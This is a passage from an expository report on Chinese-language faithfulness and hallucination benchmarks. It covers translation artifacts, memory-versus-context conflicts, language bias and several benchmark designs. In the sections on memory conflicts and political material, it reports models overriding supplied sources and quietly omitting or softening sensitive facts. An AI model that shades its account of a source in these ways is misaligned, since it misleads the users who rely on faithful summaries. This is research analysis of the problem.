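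Translation can remove an error but leave its label in place. Suppose an English source mentions one warehouse and the answer says "warehouses". The English answer is wrong, but Chinese nouns usually have no plural form, so the source and answer sentences can be identical in Chinese. The label still marks 仓库 ("warehouse") as unsupported, and a detector that correctly accepts the answer is scored as having missed a hallucination.

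Translation can introduce a contradiction when Chinese requires a distinction that English leaves open. Suppose the source and the answer both mention "her uncle". Gemma translates them under separate prompts, so it could write 舅舅 (mother's brother) in the source and 叔叔 (father's younger brother) in the answer. The Chinese answer would then contradict its source, but no label would mark the contradiction. Foreign names carry a similar risk, since many have more than one Chinese spelling.

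A translator may also correct a mistake in an answer, which would leave a hallucination label on a statement that is now true and supported by the source. In one RAGTruth answer, the third quartile splits off the "highest 75%" of the data, whereas the source has the lowest 75%. The German translation kept the error.

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler et al., 2026) reports both improvements and errors in translations of other benchmarks into European languages. One Danish translation improved on the odd English phrase "rate of speed", while another changed a shorter stopping distance into a shorter stopping time.

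Even an accurate translation may not resemble what Chinese users read. Machine-translated tests often keep English sentence structure and cultural references, according to *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025). If Gemma translates an English phrase the same way in the source and the answer, a checker can match the two more easily than it could match a Chinese document with a freely worded reply. The content of RAGTruth's Yelp records and English-language news also remains foreign after translation.

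### Measured translation errors

The best figures on translation errors in a Chinese benchmark come from mathematics. MGSM consists of 250 school problems that professionals translated into ten languages. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) retranslated questions that most strong models got wrong in translation, reworded 22 of the English originals, and improved the code that reads the final number from a model's reply.

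With all these changes, GPT5's score in Chinese rose from 94.0% to 100%. Across the 11 models tested, the average gap between English and Chinese shrank from 5.8 points to 1.4. GPT5 replaced DeepSeek V3 in first place in Chinese, although only one or two questions separated them each time.

This method misses translation errors that don't prevent models from answering correctly. One German problem had "Thursday" where the English had "Tuesday", and most models solved it anyway. In a faithfulness test, if the same error appeared only in the source text, a correct answer would be unfaithful to that text.

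Translation errors seem to affect scores more than rankings. In European languages, Thellmann and colleagues linked these errors to a loss of about 6 to 8 points in accuracy, but model rankings changed little when they estimated scores without the errors. However, their tests had fixed answers. A faithfulness label depends on whether two translated texts agree, so translation errors may invalidate it more easily.

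Software can't yet replace a human check of the translation. GPT-5.2, the best automatic checker in the same study, had an F1 of only 0.55 when its detected errors were compared with those marked by professional translators. For English-to-Chinese translation, *SiniticMTError* (2025) reports correlations below 0.5 between quality scores from humans and those from open models, including a smaller version of Gemma 3.

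In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), human raters accepted only 20% of the items they checked in a machine-translated Icelandic science test. Models handle Chinese much better than Icelandic, so the Chinese version of RAGTruth probably has far fewer flawed items, but this is a guess until someone checks the translation.

### Translated tests and native ones

*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* compares benchmark rankings of 30 models with their rankings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on model answers. In Chinese, the Spearman correlation was 0.682 for CMMLU, a test built from Chinese exams. It was 0.473 for a machine translation of MMLU, a similar English exam benchmark, and 0.487 for a human translation. XQuAD, a translated reading test and the closest of these to grounded question answering, had a correlation of only 0.110.

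Translation probably doesn't fully explain XQuAD's low correlation with user votes. ARC, a machine-translated science test, had a correlation of 0.818 and MGSM had one of 0.855, both well above the native exam test. Users also vote for many reasons besides faithfulness, so a low correlation doesn't show that XQuAD measures reading badly.

Strong models tend to do well on any test, which also complicates such comparisons. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared translated MMLU with native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Across 29 models, Kendall's tau ranged from 0.89, where the native test covered similar school subjects, to 0.51 for questions about Sweden. After controlling for model size and language proficiency, the translated score clearly helped to predict the native one in four of seven pairings. It did not clearly help for the Swedish questions,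 which were also the only ones with free-form answers. Local knowledge may matter less in a grounded test, which supplies the facts.

LettuceDetect's newer Chinese results come from text that nobody translated. LettuceDetect's *lettucedect-v2-qwen-2b*, a small generative model that lists unsupported spans, reaches an F1 of 81.8% on the original English RAGTruth. Its published results include no score on the Chinese version. They do include 300 Chinese examples from PsiloQA, the dataset that Rykov and colleagues built:

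| PsiloQA test set | F1, whole answers | F1, spans |
|---|---|---|
| English | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| Chinese | 95.2% | 59.7% |

The whole-answer scores are less impressive than they look. About 80% of PsiloQA's answers contain a hallucination, so a checker that flagged every answer would score about 89%.

PsiloQA also isn't a native counterpart to Chinese RAGTruth. GPT-4o wrote questions from Wikipedia passages in each language, other models answered them without seeing the passage, and GPT-4o marked the errors in their answers. People checked 100 of the English examples and none of the Chinese ones.

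Still, PsiloQA gives some reason to doubt that detectors always beat judges in Chinese. Rykov and colleagues compared mmBERT, fine-tuned as a detector, with Qwen2.5-32B, prompted as a judge. In English the detector won on both measures. In Chinese it was better at locating spans (61.6% overlap against 42.8%), but the judge was better at ranking unsupported characters above supported ones (77.2% average precision against 73.8%).

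The detector's Chinese score also dropped sharply on human labels. On Mu-SHROOM, the contest dataset that people annotated, its span overlap was 38.2% in Chinese and 58.0% in English, compared with 61.6% and 70.7% on PsiloQA. The two datasets differ in more than their labels, so the drop only hints that GPT-4o's Chinese labels are less reliable.

Thoresen and Smart (2026) also avoid translation in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* by having a model insert errors into correct answers about Wikipedia passages in each language. They produced data for 215 languages but trained detectors for only 30, all European.

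No published study appears to have run the same checkers on translated Chinese answers and answers originally written in Chinese, with the same task and labelling rules. Until one does, the 77.27% score applies only to Gemma's Chinese translations, and a detector could do better or worse on a company's own Chinese files. The comparison would not be expensive. Researchers could have native readers check a few hundred items of Chinese RAGTruth and label the same number of answers that models wrote from Chinese documents, then run EuroBERT and GPT-4.1-mini on both sets.

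## Do the language and cultural setting of the sources affect faithfulness?

What a model learned in training can conflict with the document it is answering from. Training data differ by language, so a model may recall a fact in English but not in Chinese. It may therefore depart from a Chinese source in different places than from an English source with the same content. The evidence for this comes mostly from short factual questions, and results are not consistently worse in Chinese.

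*Memory vs. Context* (2026) describes three kinds of conflict. The supplied text can contradict the model's memory, the supplied documents can contradict each other, or the memory can be inconsistent, so that the answer changes with the wording of the question. Changing the language can have a similar effect. According to *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026), a model may retrieve the same fact more easily in one language than in another.

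Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, measured the difference. They translated 898 questions about named entities, such as people and places, into nine languages and had people check the translations. Six models then answered from memory. GPT-4o-mini got 52.7% right in English and 27.6% in Chinese, and the gap for the other five ranged from 9 to 24 points. On a separate set of yes-or-no questions, which need more reasoning, no model's gap exceeded 9 points.

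Zhao and colleagues next took the questions that a model had answered correctly and supplied a passage in the same language with a different answer. On the entity questions, models kept the remembered answer 13.4% of the time on average. Chinese had the highest rate of the ten languages (16.4%), followed by Japanese (15.3%), and Afrikaans had the lowest (10.7%). They treat this as resilience because the passage is wrong, but it would be an error in a faithfulness test because the answer contradicts the source.

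Both rates cover only the questions that models could answer from memory, which averaged 28% of the questions in Chinese and 47% in English. Models therefore answered from memory against the source on roughly 4.6% of all the Chinese questions. The English rate must lie between 10.7% and 15.3%, or 5% to 7% of all the English questions. By this rough estimate, the error is no more common in Chinese, despite the higher Chinese rate. That rate may be higher because the facts a model knows in Chinese are the most famous ones, which a source would be less likely to override in any language.

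On the reasoning questions, the average rate at which models kept their remembered answer rose to 28.4%, and English had one of the highest rates, at over 30%. The task evidently matters as much as the language. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts between memory and context do little harm in tasks that need little knowledge, so the effect may be weaker in summarisation than in question answering. It also warns that a judge's own knowledge can bias its verdicts, which is a particular risk when a Chinese source is deliberately counterfactual.

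### When Chinese and English documents disagree

A search in both languages may return a Chinese page with one date and an English page with another. A faithful answer would report both. Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *X-MADAM-RAG*, built a benchmark for this situation, X-RAMDocs-ZHEN. It has 300 items, 175 with a Chinese question and 125 with an English one, and 534 short pieces of evidence, half in each language. The items fall into six groups of 50:

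| Group | Chinese evidence supports | English evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reference answer | (none supplied) |
| 2 | (none supplied) | The reference answer |
| 3 | The reference answer | The reference answer |
| 4 | The reference answer | A different answer |
| 5 | A different answer | The reference answer |
| 6 | One of two conflicting answers | The other answer (34 items also include noise) |

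Kang and colleagues tested one language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in three set-ups. In the simplest, the model received all the evidence in a single prompt and had to answer and flag any conflict. The second grouped the evidence by language. In the third, X-MADAM-RAG, the model extracted an answer from each document separately. A program then grouped matching answers and listed them all if there was more than one group.

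They also ran a simple extractor that uses no language model and looks for set phrases such as "the answer is" or 答案是. It scored 100%. The evidence evidently followed such regular templates that a system could pass the test without understanding it. Kang and colleagues therefore rewrote the evidence to remove the phrases while keeping the answers, and retested 100 items. Each cell below gives the original score first and the score on the rewritten evidence second, in per cent:

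| Method | Matches the reference answer | Reports the conflict, where there is one | Gives an answer that no document supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 87.0 → 65.0 | 74.0 → 62.0 | 8.0 → 19.0 |
| Evidence grouped by language | 89.0 → 68.0 | 75.3 → 64.0 | 10.7 → 30.0 |
| X-MADAM-RAG | 96.7 → 30.0 | 100 → 58.0 | 2.0 → 5.0 |
| Phrase extractor, no model | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

X-MADAM-RAG went from the best of the three model-based methods at matching the reference answer to the worst. When Kang and colleagues gave the same pipeline the correct answer for each document, it scored 100% on both versions, so the failures came from extracting the answers, not combining them.

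The last column resembles a hallucination rate, but a program computed it by matching strings and could have counted correct answers in different words as unsupported. Nobody has checked the items by hand. The 300 items come from only 54 source records, so they provide less independent evidence than 300 items from separate records would.

The benchmark shows that a small model can miss about a quarter of the conflicts between short, formulaic texts, even when asked about them. No group has two conflicting documents in the same language, so the benchmark can't show whether the difference in language causes the misses. Groups 4 and 5 could reveal whether the model favours Chinese or English evidence, but Kang and colleagues don't report results by direction.

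Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, tested which language a model favors when sources conflict. They inserted two sentences, one in English and one in Chinese, into a collection of news articles. Each sentence named a different person as, for example, the original lead singer of the band Cinderfax. They then swapped the languages and asked the model again. A model that picks the Chinese sentence both times is choosing by language. The band and the surnames were made up, so the models couldn't answer from memory. The full experiment covered 12 models and five languages.

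Almost every answer gave one name and ignored the other. GPT-5.2 gave both names in 0 of 2,400 trials with about 1,000 words of text, and in 13 of 2,400 with about 25,000 words. Östling and Kurfalı had asked for "only the full name", which discourages a longer reply, but most conflicts still went unreported when they removed that instruction. By contrast, the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B reported 74% of the conflicts in X-RAMDocs-ZHEN, probably because it was asked about them and given much shorter texts.

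In the longest texts, models generally favoured the Chinese sentence. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-8B were among those that preferred Chinese, and most models neglected Russian. Models also tended to favour the language of the question. Those trained in mainland China had similar but somewhat stronger preferences than the others, and only they showed a slight bias against English. A developer's location therefore seems a poor predictor of how a model will handle bilingual evidence.

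### Which documents a model cites

Models may also have a language preference when the documents agree. Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, tested this with everyday questions from Reddit and English web documents that people had collected to answer them. OpenAI's o3 wrote a short report on each question with citations, and automatic checks left 792 statements with a reliable citation. Ki and colleagues then gave each tested model the question, the documents and one statement, cut off just before the document number, and checked whether the model supplied the right number. They repeated this with only the cited document translated. These are the shares of correct citations, in per cent:

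| Model | Cited document in English | Cited document in Chinese | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 86.2 | 75.4 | −10.8 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 85.9 | 74.1 | −11.8 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 83.0 | 73.5 | −9.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 67.4 | 59.9 | −7.5 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 62.6 | 49.2 | −13.4 |
| Aya23 8B | 60.0 | 46.3 | −13.7 |

Every model did worse with the Chinese document, but the six rank in the same order in both columns, so Kendall's tau is 1. This agreement is weaker evidence than a tau of 1 suggests, because the models differ greatly in size and the question, the statement and the other documents were always in English.

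A wrong citation here doesn't mean that the statement is a hallucination, because the statement was already written and supported, and the model only had to identify the supporting document. Ki and colleagues interpret the drop as a preference for English, but matching an English sentence to a Chinese text may just be harder for the model. The results of their next test fit either explanation. They translated the questions into eight other languages and had a new report written for each from translated documents. In 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, citations were most accurate when the right document was in the question's language and the rest were in English.

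The preference can also lead a model to the wrong document. A test with 231 Wikipedia questions gave each model one relevant document and one irrelevant one. Compared with having both documents in English, accuracy fell when only the relevant one was in another language and rose when only the irrelevant one was. A model answering an English question may therefore cite a loosely related English page instead of a relevant Chinese source.

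Many systems have a reranker, which sorts the passages that a search finds and passes only the top few to the model. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested rerankers on about 2,700 questions in each of 13 languages. For each question, a search found 50 Wikipedia passages in any of those languages, and a reranker kept five. With the widely used BGE reranker, roughly 60% to 70% of the passages kept were in English or the language of the question.

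To estimate the cost, Wang and colleagues sorted the 50 passages by language, had the model answer from each language's top five separately, and kept the best answer. The scores below are the percentage of the reference answer's three-character sequences that also appear in the model's answer:

| Generator | English questions, BGE reranker | Chinese questions, BGE reranker | Chinese questions, best single language |
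|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 21.7 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 29.0 | 42.8 |

The gains of 12 and 14 points in Chinese show that useful passages were often available but unused. But these gains overstate the harm from language bias, because the last column reports the best of several attempts, and some attempts will succeed by luck. When Wang and colleagues retrained the BGE reranker to reduce the bias, Llama's average score across the 13 languages rose by only 1.0 point, while the estimated ceiling was 14.7 points higher.

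The English and Chinese columns aren't directly comparable either, since three Chinese characters can be a person's whole name and three English letters rarely are. But Llama is ahead on the English questions and Qwen on the Chinese ones, with both rerankers tested. The score measures whether an answer is correct, so this doesn't prove that the models' order for faithfulness would also change between languages.

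A poor selection of passages can still lead to hallucination. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, someone asks who plays the blue lady in the film *The Fifth Element*. The reranker put uninformative passages in the language of the question in the top five places and the passage with the answer tenth, and the model made up an answer. But passing on passages in more languages may not be enough. On *XRAG*, a test based on recent news (Liu, Trenous and colleagues, 2025), five models struggled mainly with reasoning over documents in different languages.

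### Errors about Chinese customs and history

The tests above mostly use translated questions or documents, so they say little about subjects that are specific to China. HalluQA does cover such subjects. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models*, wrote its 450 questions in Chinese and kept those that models of the time tended to get wrong. For example:

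- 月亮上有一颗什么树？ (What tree is there on the moon?) The wrong answer is an osmanthus, which comes from a legend.
- 所有中国人在冬至这一天都会吃什么食物？ (What food do all Chinese people eat at the winter solstice?) The wrong answer is dumplings, because customs vary.
- 我在爷爷的100岁寿宴上可不可以祝他长命百岁？ (May I wish my grandfather a life of a hundred years at his 100th birthday banquet?) The wrong answer is yes, because he has already reached that age.

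Of the 24 models tested, 18 gave acceptable answers less than half the time, and none reached 70%. GPT-4 marked the answers and agreed with human markers on about 93% of a sample. Baidu's ERNIE-Bot, a chatbot with access to search, did best. As a group, chatbots with search did much better than others on knowledge questions but only slightly better on misleading questions like the three above.

Like Chinese SimpleQA, HalluQA is a closed-book test. It compares answers with reference answers, not with a document supplied to the model, so it measures factuality. It also counts most refusals as hallucinations. A model's HalluQA score therefore can't stand in for a faithfulness score, but the questions suggest what a culture-specific faithfulness error might look like. These examples are constructed:

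| Source | Unfaithful answer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 相传月亮上有一棵桂树。 (Legend has it that an osmanthus grows on the moon.) | 月亮上有一棵桂树。 (An osmanthus grows on the moon.) | The answer presents a legend as fact. |
| 庙会在五月初五举行。 (The temple fair is on the fifth day of the fifth lunar month.) | 庙会在5月5日举行。 (The temple fair is on 5 May.) | The date is several weeks too early. |
| 他今年虚岁六十。 (He is sixty by the traditional count.) | 他今年六十周岁。 (He is sixty in full years.) | The traditional count starts at one and adds a year each New Year, so he is 58 or 59. |

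In the second and third rows, the answers repeat the source's numbers, so a checker that compares only numbers would accept them. A translated English benchmark such as Chinese RAGTruth is also unlikely to contain many lunar dates or traditional ages.

### Politically sensitive material

Political content raises a different problem, because a model might leave it out or soften it. Suppose a source says that police dispersed a demonstration and detained 12 people. A summary that mentions only the dispersal is faithful, since the source supports everything in it. A summary that says the demonstrators left voluntarily contradicts the source. A hallucination rate would count the second summary but not the first, so detecting omissions also requires checking which of the source's facts the summary includes.

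No published test appears to give models politically sensitive Chinese documents and check whether their answers are faithful to them. The closest studies ask models about political subjects without supplying a source, and several found omissions or differences between languages.

Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, use "censorship bias" to mean the effect of training a model on text that has passed through state censorship. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more positively when asked in Chinese. In a news report on the study, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, Osmonbekov (2026) writes that the Chinese answer was more favourable 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

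Waight and colleagues also trained Llama 2 13B on 6,400 examples of state-scripted news. Its answers were then more favourable than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. This is good evidence that training text can shift a model's account of China. The shift could plausibly carry over when the model restates a critical Chinese article, but the article might instead override the shift, as contradicting passages usually did in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

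Other studies looked for omissions. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about political figures in six languages and found refusals and answers that left out key facts, mostly on topics sensitive for the provider's home audience. Euronews (2026) reports an example from another study, in which a Chinese model asked about internet censorship didn't mention the Great Firewall, the state's system for blocking websites. It answered instead that the authorities "manage the internet in accordance with the law."

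The closest parallel to a supplied document is DeepSeek's visible reasoning, which *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared with the model's final answers on 646 sensitive topics. Only 12 topics led to an error message or an empty reply. But on subjects such as social rights and environmental protests, the answers often diverged from the reasoning, with some of its content missing. The model had evidently produced the information and then left it out, roughly as a selective summary omits parts of its source.

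A service can also withhold an answer that its model has written. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2025 test of five Chinese chatbots with web search turned on. The researchers asked each of 80 sensitive questions five times in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and recorded what the servers sent as well as what the user saw. In one example, Qwen's service searched for material on mass surveillance in China, found pages from Wikipedia and Human Rights Watch, and began an answer that cited its sources, but a content warning then replaced the text.

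In 121 of Kimi's 1,200 runs, the chatbot found search results, but a filter blocked the reply before the answer began. Baidu's chatbot often sent a complete answer to the browser but displayed only the first part. Someone who scored the visible text would blame the model for an omission that the website caused.

For four of the five services, the number of questions blocked at least once differed by only two between simplified Chinese and English. Qwen's service blocked 24 of the 80 questions in simplified Chinese and 16 in English. These figures describe the websites in early 2025, and a benchmark that runs an open-weight model locally would avoid their filters.

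Newer models vary widely in how they handle criticism of China. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factually grounded claims critical of China. Compared with other political topics, compliance dropped by less than 10 points for ten of the models and by 64 points for Kimi K3. The filter used by Kimi K3's provider blocked 55 of 200 prompts.

Such refusals can distort a faithfulness ranking, depending on how a benchmark counts them. If a service blocks 20 of 100 answers and 8 of the remaining 80 contain a hallucination, its hallucination rate is 10% when only delivered answers are counted and 8% when all questions are. A model that answered all 100 questions and hallucinated in 9 would rank ahead of it by the first method and behind it by the second. Restaurant records and medical leaflets should rarely trigger a filter, but Chinese news articles could do so often enough to affect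 the ranking.

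## Which benchmarks test question answering from Chinese documents?

Many Chinese hallucination benchmarks, including HalluQA, are closed-book, so the model is given no documents. Others supply documents but measure correctness by comparing the model's answer with a reference answer. Only a few check whether the documents support the model's answer.

*CRUD-RAG* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can answer questions from retrieved news articles, comparing their answers with reference answers. For *CITECHECK* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether the cited documents support statements from a retrieval system. *ANAH* (Ji, Gu and colleagues, 2024) labels each sentence of an answer against an encyclopedia article, which only one of the two models generating the answers had seen. *C-FAITH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues,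 2025) use questions written from documents, but their main tests are closed-book.

| Benchmark | Does the model see a document? | Source texts | Size | Who made the labels or reference answers | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteCheck (2025) | Yes | Documents found by a search | 11,796 statements | People | Support in the cited documents |
| ANAH (2024) | For about half the answers | Encyclopedia articles | 5,582 Chinese sentences | GPT-4, then people | Support in the article |
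| CRUD-RAG (2024) | Yes | Chinese news | 9,580 questions | GPT-4, with some human review | Match with a reference answer |
| Chinese SimpleQA (2025) | In one experiment | Encyclopedias and other texts | 3,000 questions | A language model, then people | Match with a reference answer |
| C-FAITH (2025) | Almost certainly not | Encyclopedia entries | 60,702 items | Qwen2-72B, with samples checked by people | Match with a reference answer |
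| HalluQA (2023) | No | None | 450 questions | People | Match with reference answers |

The model scores in CRUD-RAG, ANAH and HalluQA are out of date, since the newest model in any of them dates from mid-2024. The benchmarks' scoring methods are still relevant because newer tests involve the same choices.

### Scoring against a reference answer

CRUD-RAG has four tasks, named after the basic database operations create, read, update and delete. Question answering is the "read" task, and the others are continuing a text, correcting errors and summarising. Lyu and colleagues collected Chinese news published after July 2023, which the models of the time had not seen in training. GPT-4 wrote 3,199 questions that need one article to answer, 3,192 that need two and 3,189 that need three. For each question, the model being tested receives the most relevant passages from a search of 86,834 articles.

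Three native speakers reviewed a fifth of the data and found that 5.8% of the questions needed changes. They spent about 20 seconds on each question and mainly checked its wording, so their review is weak evidence that GPT-4's reference answers are right.

Lyu and colleagues score the answers with their own metric, RAGQuestEval. One of their reference answers is about vouchers for sports venues:

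西安市发放500万元体育消费券，市民可在173家场馆使用。
(Xi'an has issued 5 million yuan in sports vouchers, which residents can use at 173 venues.)

The metric works in three steps:

1. **Write questions.** A model picks out the names and noun phrases in the reference answer and writes a question about each, such as which city issued the vouchers, how much they are worth and how many venues accept them.
2. **Answer them twice.** A model answers each question once from the reference and once from the tested model's answer. If the text doesn't contain the information, it returns "unanswerable".
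3. **Compare.** Recall is the share of questions that the tested model's answer can answer. Precision is the average overlap between the two sets of answers, leaving out the unanswerable ones.

Suppose the metric produces those three questions and treats each number as one unit. Four constructed answers would then get these scores, if the article gives no expiry date:

| Tested answer | Recall | Precision | Faithful to the article? |
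|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an, 5 million yuan, 173 venues | 3/3 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Xi'an, 5 million yuan, 173 venues, valid until the end of the year | 3/3 | 1.00 | No |
| Xi'an, 5 million yuan | 2/3 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Xi'an, 5 million yuan, 137 venues | 3/3 | 0.67 | No |

The made-up expiry date in the second answer does not lower the score, because all the questions come from the reference and none is about that date. Baseless additions like this were the most common kind of hallucination in RAGTruth. The wrong number in the fourth answer does lower the score. (The printed formula for precision divides by all the questions, which would give the third answer 0.67, but the definition in words and the worked example leave out the unanswerable ones.) Precision also depends on wording, since 五百万元 and 500万元 are the same amount but only their last two characters match.

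RAGQuestEval is based on QuestEval, which measures faithfulness by comparing a summary with its source. Lyu and colleagues compare the output with a reference answer instead, because the search may return irrelevant or incorrect passages, and a finished system shouldn't be rewarded for agreeing with those. This is a reasonable way to test a whole system, but an answer can lose points for accurately repeating a bad passage. In CRUD-RAG's summarisation task, the searchable collection doesn't include the articles behind the reference summaries, so a model can lose recall for omitting a fact that it never received.

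These are RAGQuestEval scores for five of the eight models tested, in per cent:

| Generator | One article: precision | One article: recall | Three articles: precision | Three articles: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65 | 67 | 44 | 64 |
| Qwen2-7B | 60 | 72 | 46 | 55 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 54 | 77 | 41 | 56 |
| GPT-4 | 53 | 62 | 48 | 56 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53 | 71 | 40 | 51 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4 had the lowest recall of all eight models on one-article questions and the highest on three-article questions. Kendall's tau between the rankings on these two question types is 0 for recall and 0.64 for precision. The order of models can therefore change greatly within one Chinese benchmark, with the same news sources and metric, just because the questions become harder. A Chinese and an English test that differ in difficulty could rank models differently for the same reason.

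The models' ranking also depends on the metric. On one-article questions, GPT-3.5-turbo ranks first and Qwen2-7B last by BLEU, an older score based on word overlap, but Qwen2-7B ranks second in precision. Search settings affect the scores as well. When Lyu and colleagues cut the articles into pieces eight times as long and gave the model an eighth as many, GPT-3.5-turbo's precision on three-article questions rose from 35% to 44%. That gain is larger than GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5-turbo under the standard settings.

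CRUD-RAG also has 5,130 items in which a model must correct a hallucination using retrieved news. In one, a text says that China and Saudi Arabia have had diplomatic relations for 25 years, but the news article says 26. GPT-4's precision on this task was 69%, compared with 65% for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it wrote the reference corrections.

### What search did for Chinese SimpleQA scores

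Chinese SimpleQA also uses reference answers. It has 3,000 short factual questions on 99 subjects, and its main results come from 41 models answering from memory. He and colleagues then gave seven of the models Google search results. The scores below combine the share of all questions that a model answered correctly with the share it got right among those it attempted:

| Generator | From memory | With search |
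|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.7 | 81.8 |
| Qwen-Max | 57.4 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50.2 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 41.1 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.8 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.3 | 72.5 |

With search, the gap between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-3B fell from 42.4 points to 9.3. The models' ranking stayed the same apart from one tie, though the top five scores are now so close that their order means little. Even Qwen2.5-3B with search scored higher than GPT-4o without it.

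The judge compared each answer with the reference answer and not with the retrieved pages, so the scores don't show that small models are almost as faithful to those pages as large ones. A correct answer drawn from training data would get full marks, and one that accurately repeated an incorrect page would get none. GPT-4o could already answer 59% of the questions without searching, so many of its correct answers may not have depended on the search. The answers also average only about six tokens, which leaves little room for the unsupported details that appear in longer ones.

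The way He and colleagues chose the questions probably also raised the scores with search. While building the benchmark, they ran each question through a similar search system and deleted those with contradictory results, so a search tends to find a clear answer to the remaining questions. A company's own files may be much less consistent.

### Does the cited passage support the statement?

CiteCheck compares statements directly with the documents they cite. Xu and colleagues gave a retrieval system 11,307 Chinese questions, some with false or unverifiable premises. Most of the questions came from question-and-answer sites and existing datasets, including RGB, a bilingual news benchmark. The system found five documents for each question and wrote an answer with numbered citations. Annotators from a professional labelling firm then judged whether the documents cited for a statement in the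 answer together fully supported it.

In one example, the question is why each piece of a cut-up hologram still shows the whole image. According to the answer, if part of a hologram is missing, the information about that part of space is lost and the image is incomplete. In the cited document, this is a description of ordinary photographs, in contrast to holograms, so the statement contradicts its source even though it repeats much of the wording. In another example, an answer about lightning includes the claim that a building in Newcastle, Australia, remained structurally sound after a strike. The cited document mentions the strike and a loud crack, but not the state of the building.

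About 9% of the statements lacked full support, 1,006 in all. At that rate, collecting the several thousand errors needed to train a detector would be very expensive, so Xu and colleagues made most of them artificially. HaluEval and similar benchmarks put the error in the answer. CiteCheck's developers instead left the answer alone and had GPT-4o edit the cited document, in one of two ways:

- It changed a detail, so that the document no longer agreed with the statement.
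- It deleted the information that supported the statement.

GPT-4o had to keep the rest of the document consistent with the change, and annotators discarded edits that were incoherent or still left the statement supported. The training set has 4,898 of these altered examples and 4,898 supported statements. The development and test sets contain only unaltered output from the retrieval system. Each has 500 supported and 500 unsupported statements. Xu and colleagues estimate that this approach cut annotation costs by 86%.

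They prompted three large models as judges and fine-tuned three smaller ones as detectors. The first three columns of figures are their results on the development set. The last is a calculation from those results of the F1 that each checker would get if 9% of statements were unsupported, as in the system's actual output. All figures are in per cent:

| Checker | Supported statements accepted | Unsupported statements flagged | Accuracy | F1 at a 9% error rate |
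|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 91.6 | 91.2 | 91.4 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 95.0 | 87.4 | 91.2 | 73 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 91.2 | 87.8 | 89.5 | 63 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 97.0 | 70.4 | 83.7 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-Plus, prompted | 97.0 | 66.2 | 81.6 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 99.2 | 39.6 | 69.4 | 54 |

The prompted judges accepted too many unsupported statements, with DeepSeek-V3 missing 60% of them. On RAGTruth, GPT-4-turbo instead flagged too many answers, but the prompts and labelling rules were also different, so the difference may not be due to language.

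The fine-tuned detectors have the highest accuracy, and results on the test set were similar (90.6% for Llama and 83.9% for GPT-4o). The detectors were trained on altered documents and then found natural errors, so the artificial examples were evidently useful for training. Their advantage over the judges is less clear in realistic use. When supported statements outnumber unsupported ones ten to one, only about half of Llama's flags would be correct, compared with 70% of GPT-4o's, and Llama falls from first place to fourth by F1. Llama would still be the better choice for someone who wants to miss as few errors as possible and can check the false alarms.

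Two features of the data could affect these results. The annotators saw the passages GPT-4o had marked as relevant, which could have made their labels agree more with GPT-4o's judgements. The training and test statements also come from the same retrieval system. Xu and colleagues note that they had no other Chinese test set for checking whether the detectors generalise.

The 9% figure is not a hallucination rate for the system's answers. If the system takes a fact from the second document but cites the fourth, CiteCheck counts the statement as unsupported, even though it agrees with the text the system was given. CiteCheck also leaves out statements without a citation. It is still the closest of these benchmarks to a test of faithfulness checking on natural Chinese output. Bi'anBench also tests checkers.

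Citations can fail in more ways when a document is long and technical. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) tests Chinese legal research reports on 72 tasks. It checks separately whether each cited authority exists, whether the report describes it accurately, and whether it applies to the issue. The second check is the closest to faithfulness. A system can fail the third by citing a real law and summarising it correctly when the law doesn't cover the case.

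Systems that cited more sources or covered more of the requested structure could still misuse their sources. Reports improved more clearly when the developers gave systems feedback on all three questions than when the only change was removing citations to nonexistent authorities.

### Labels for each sentence

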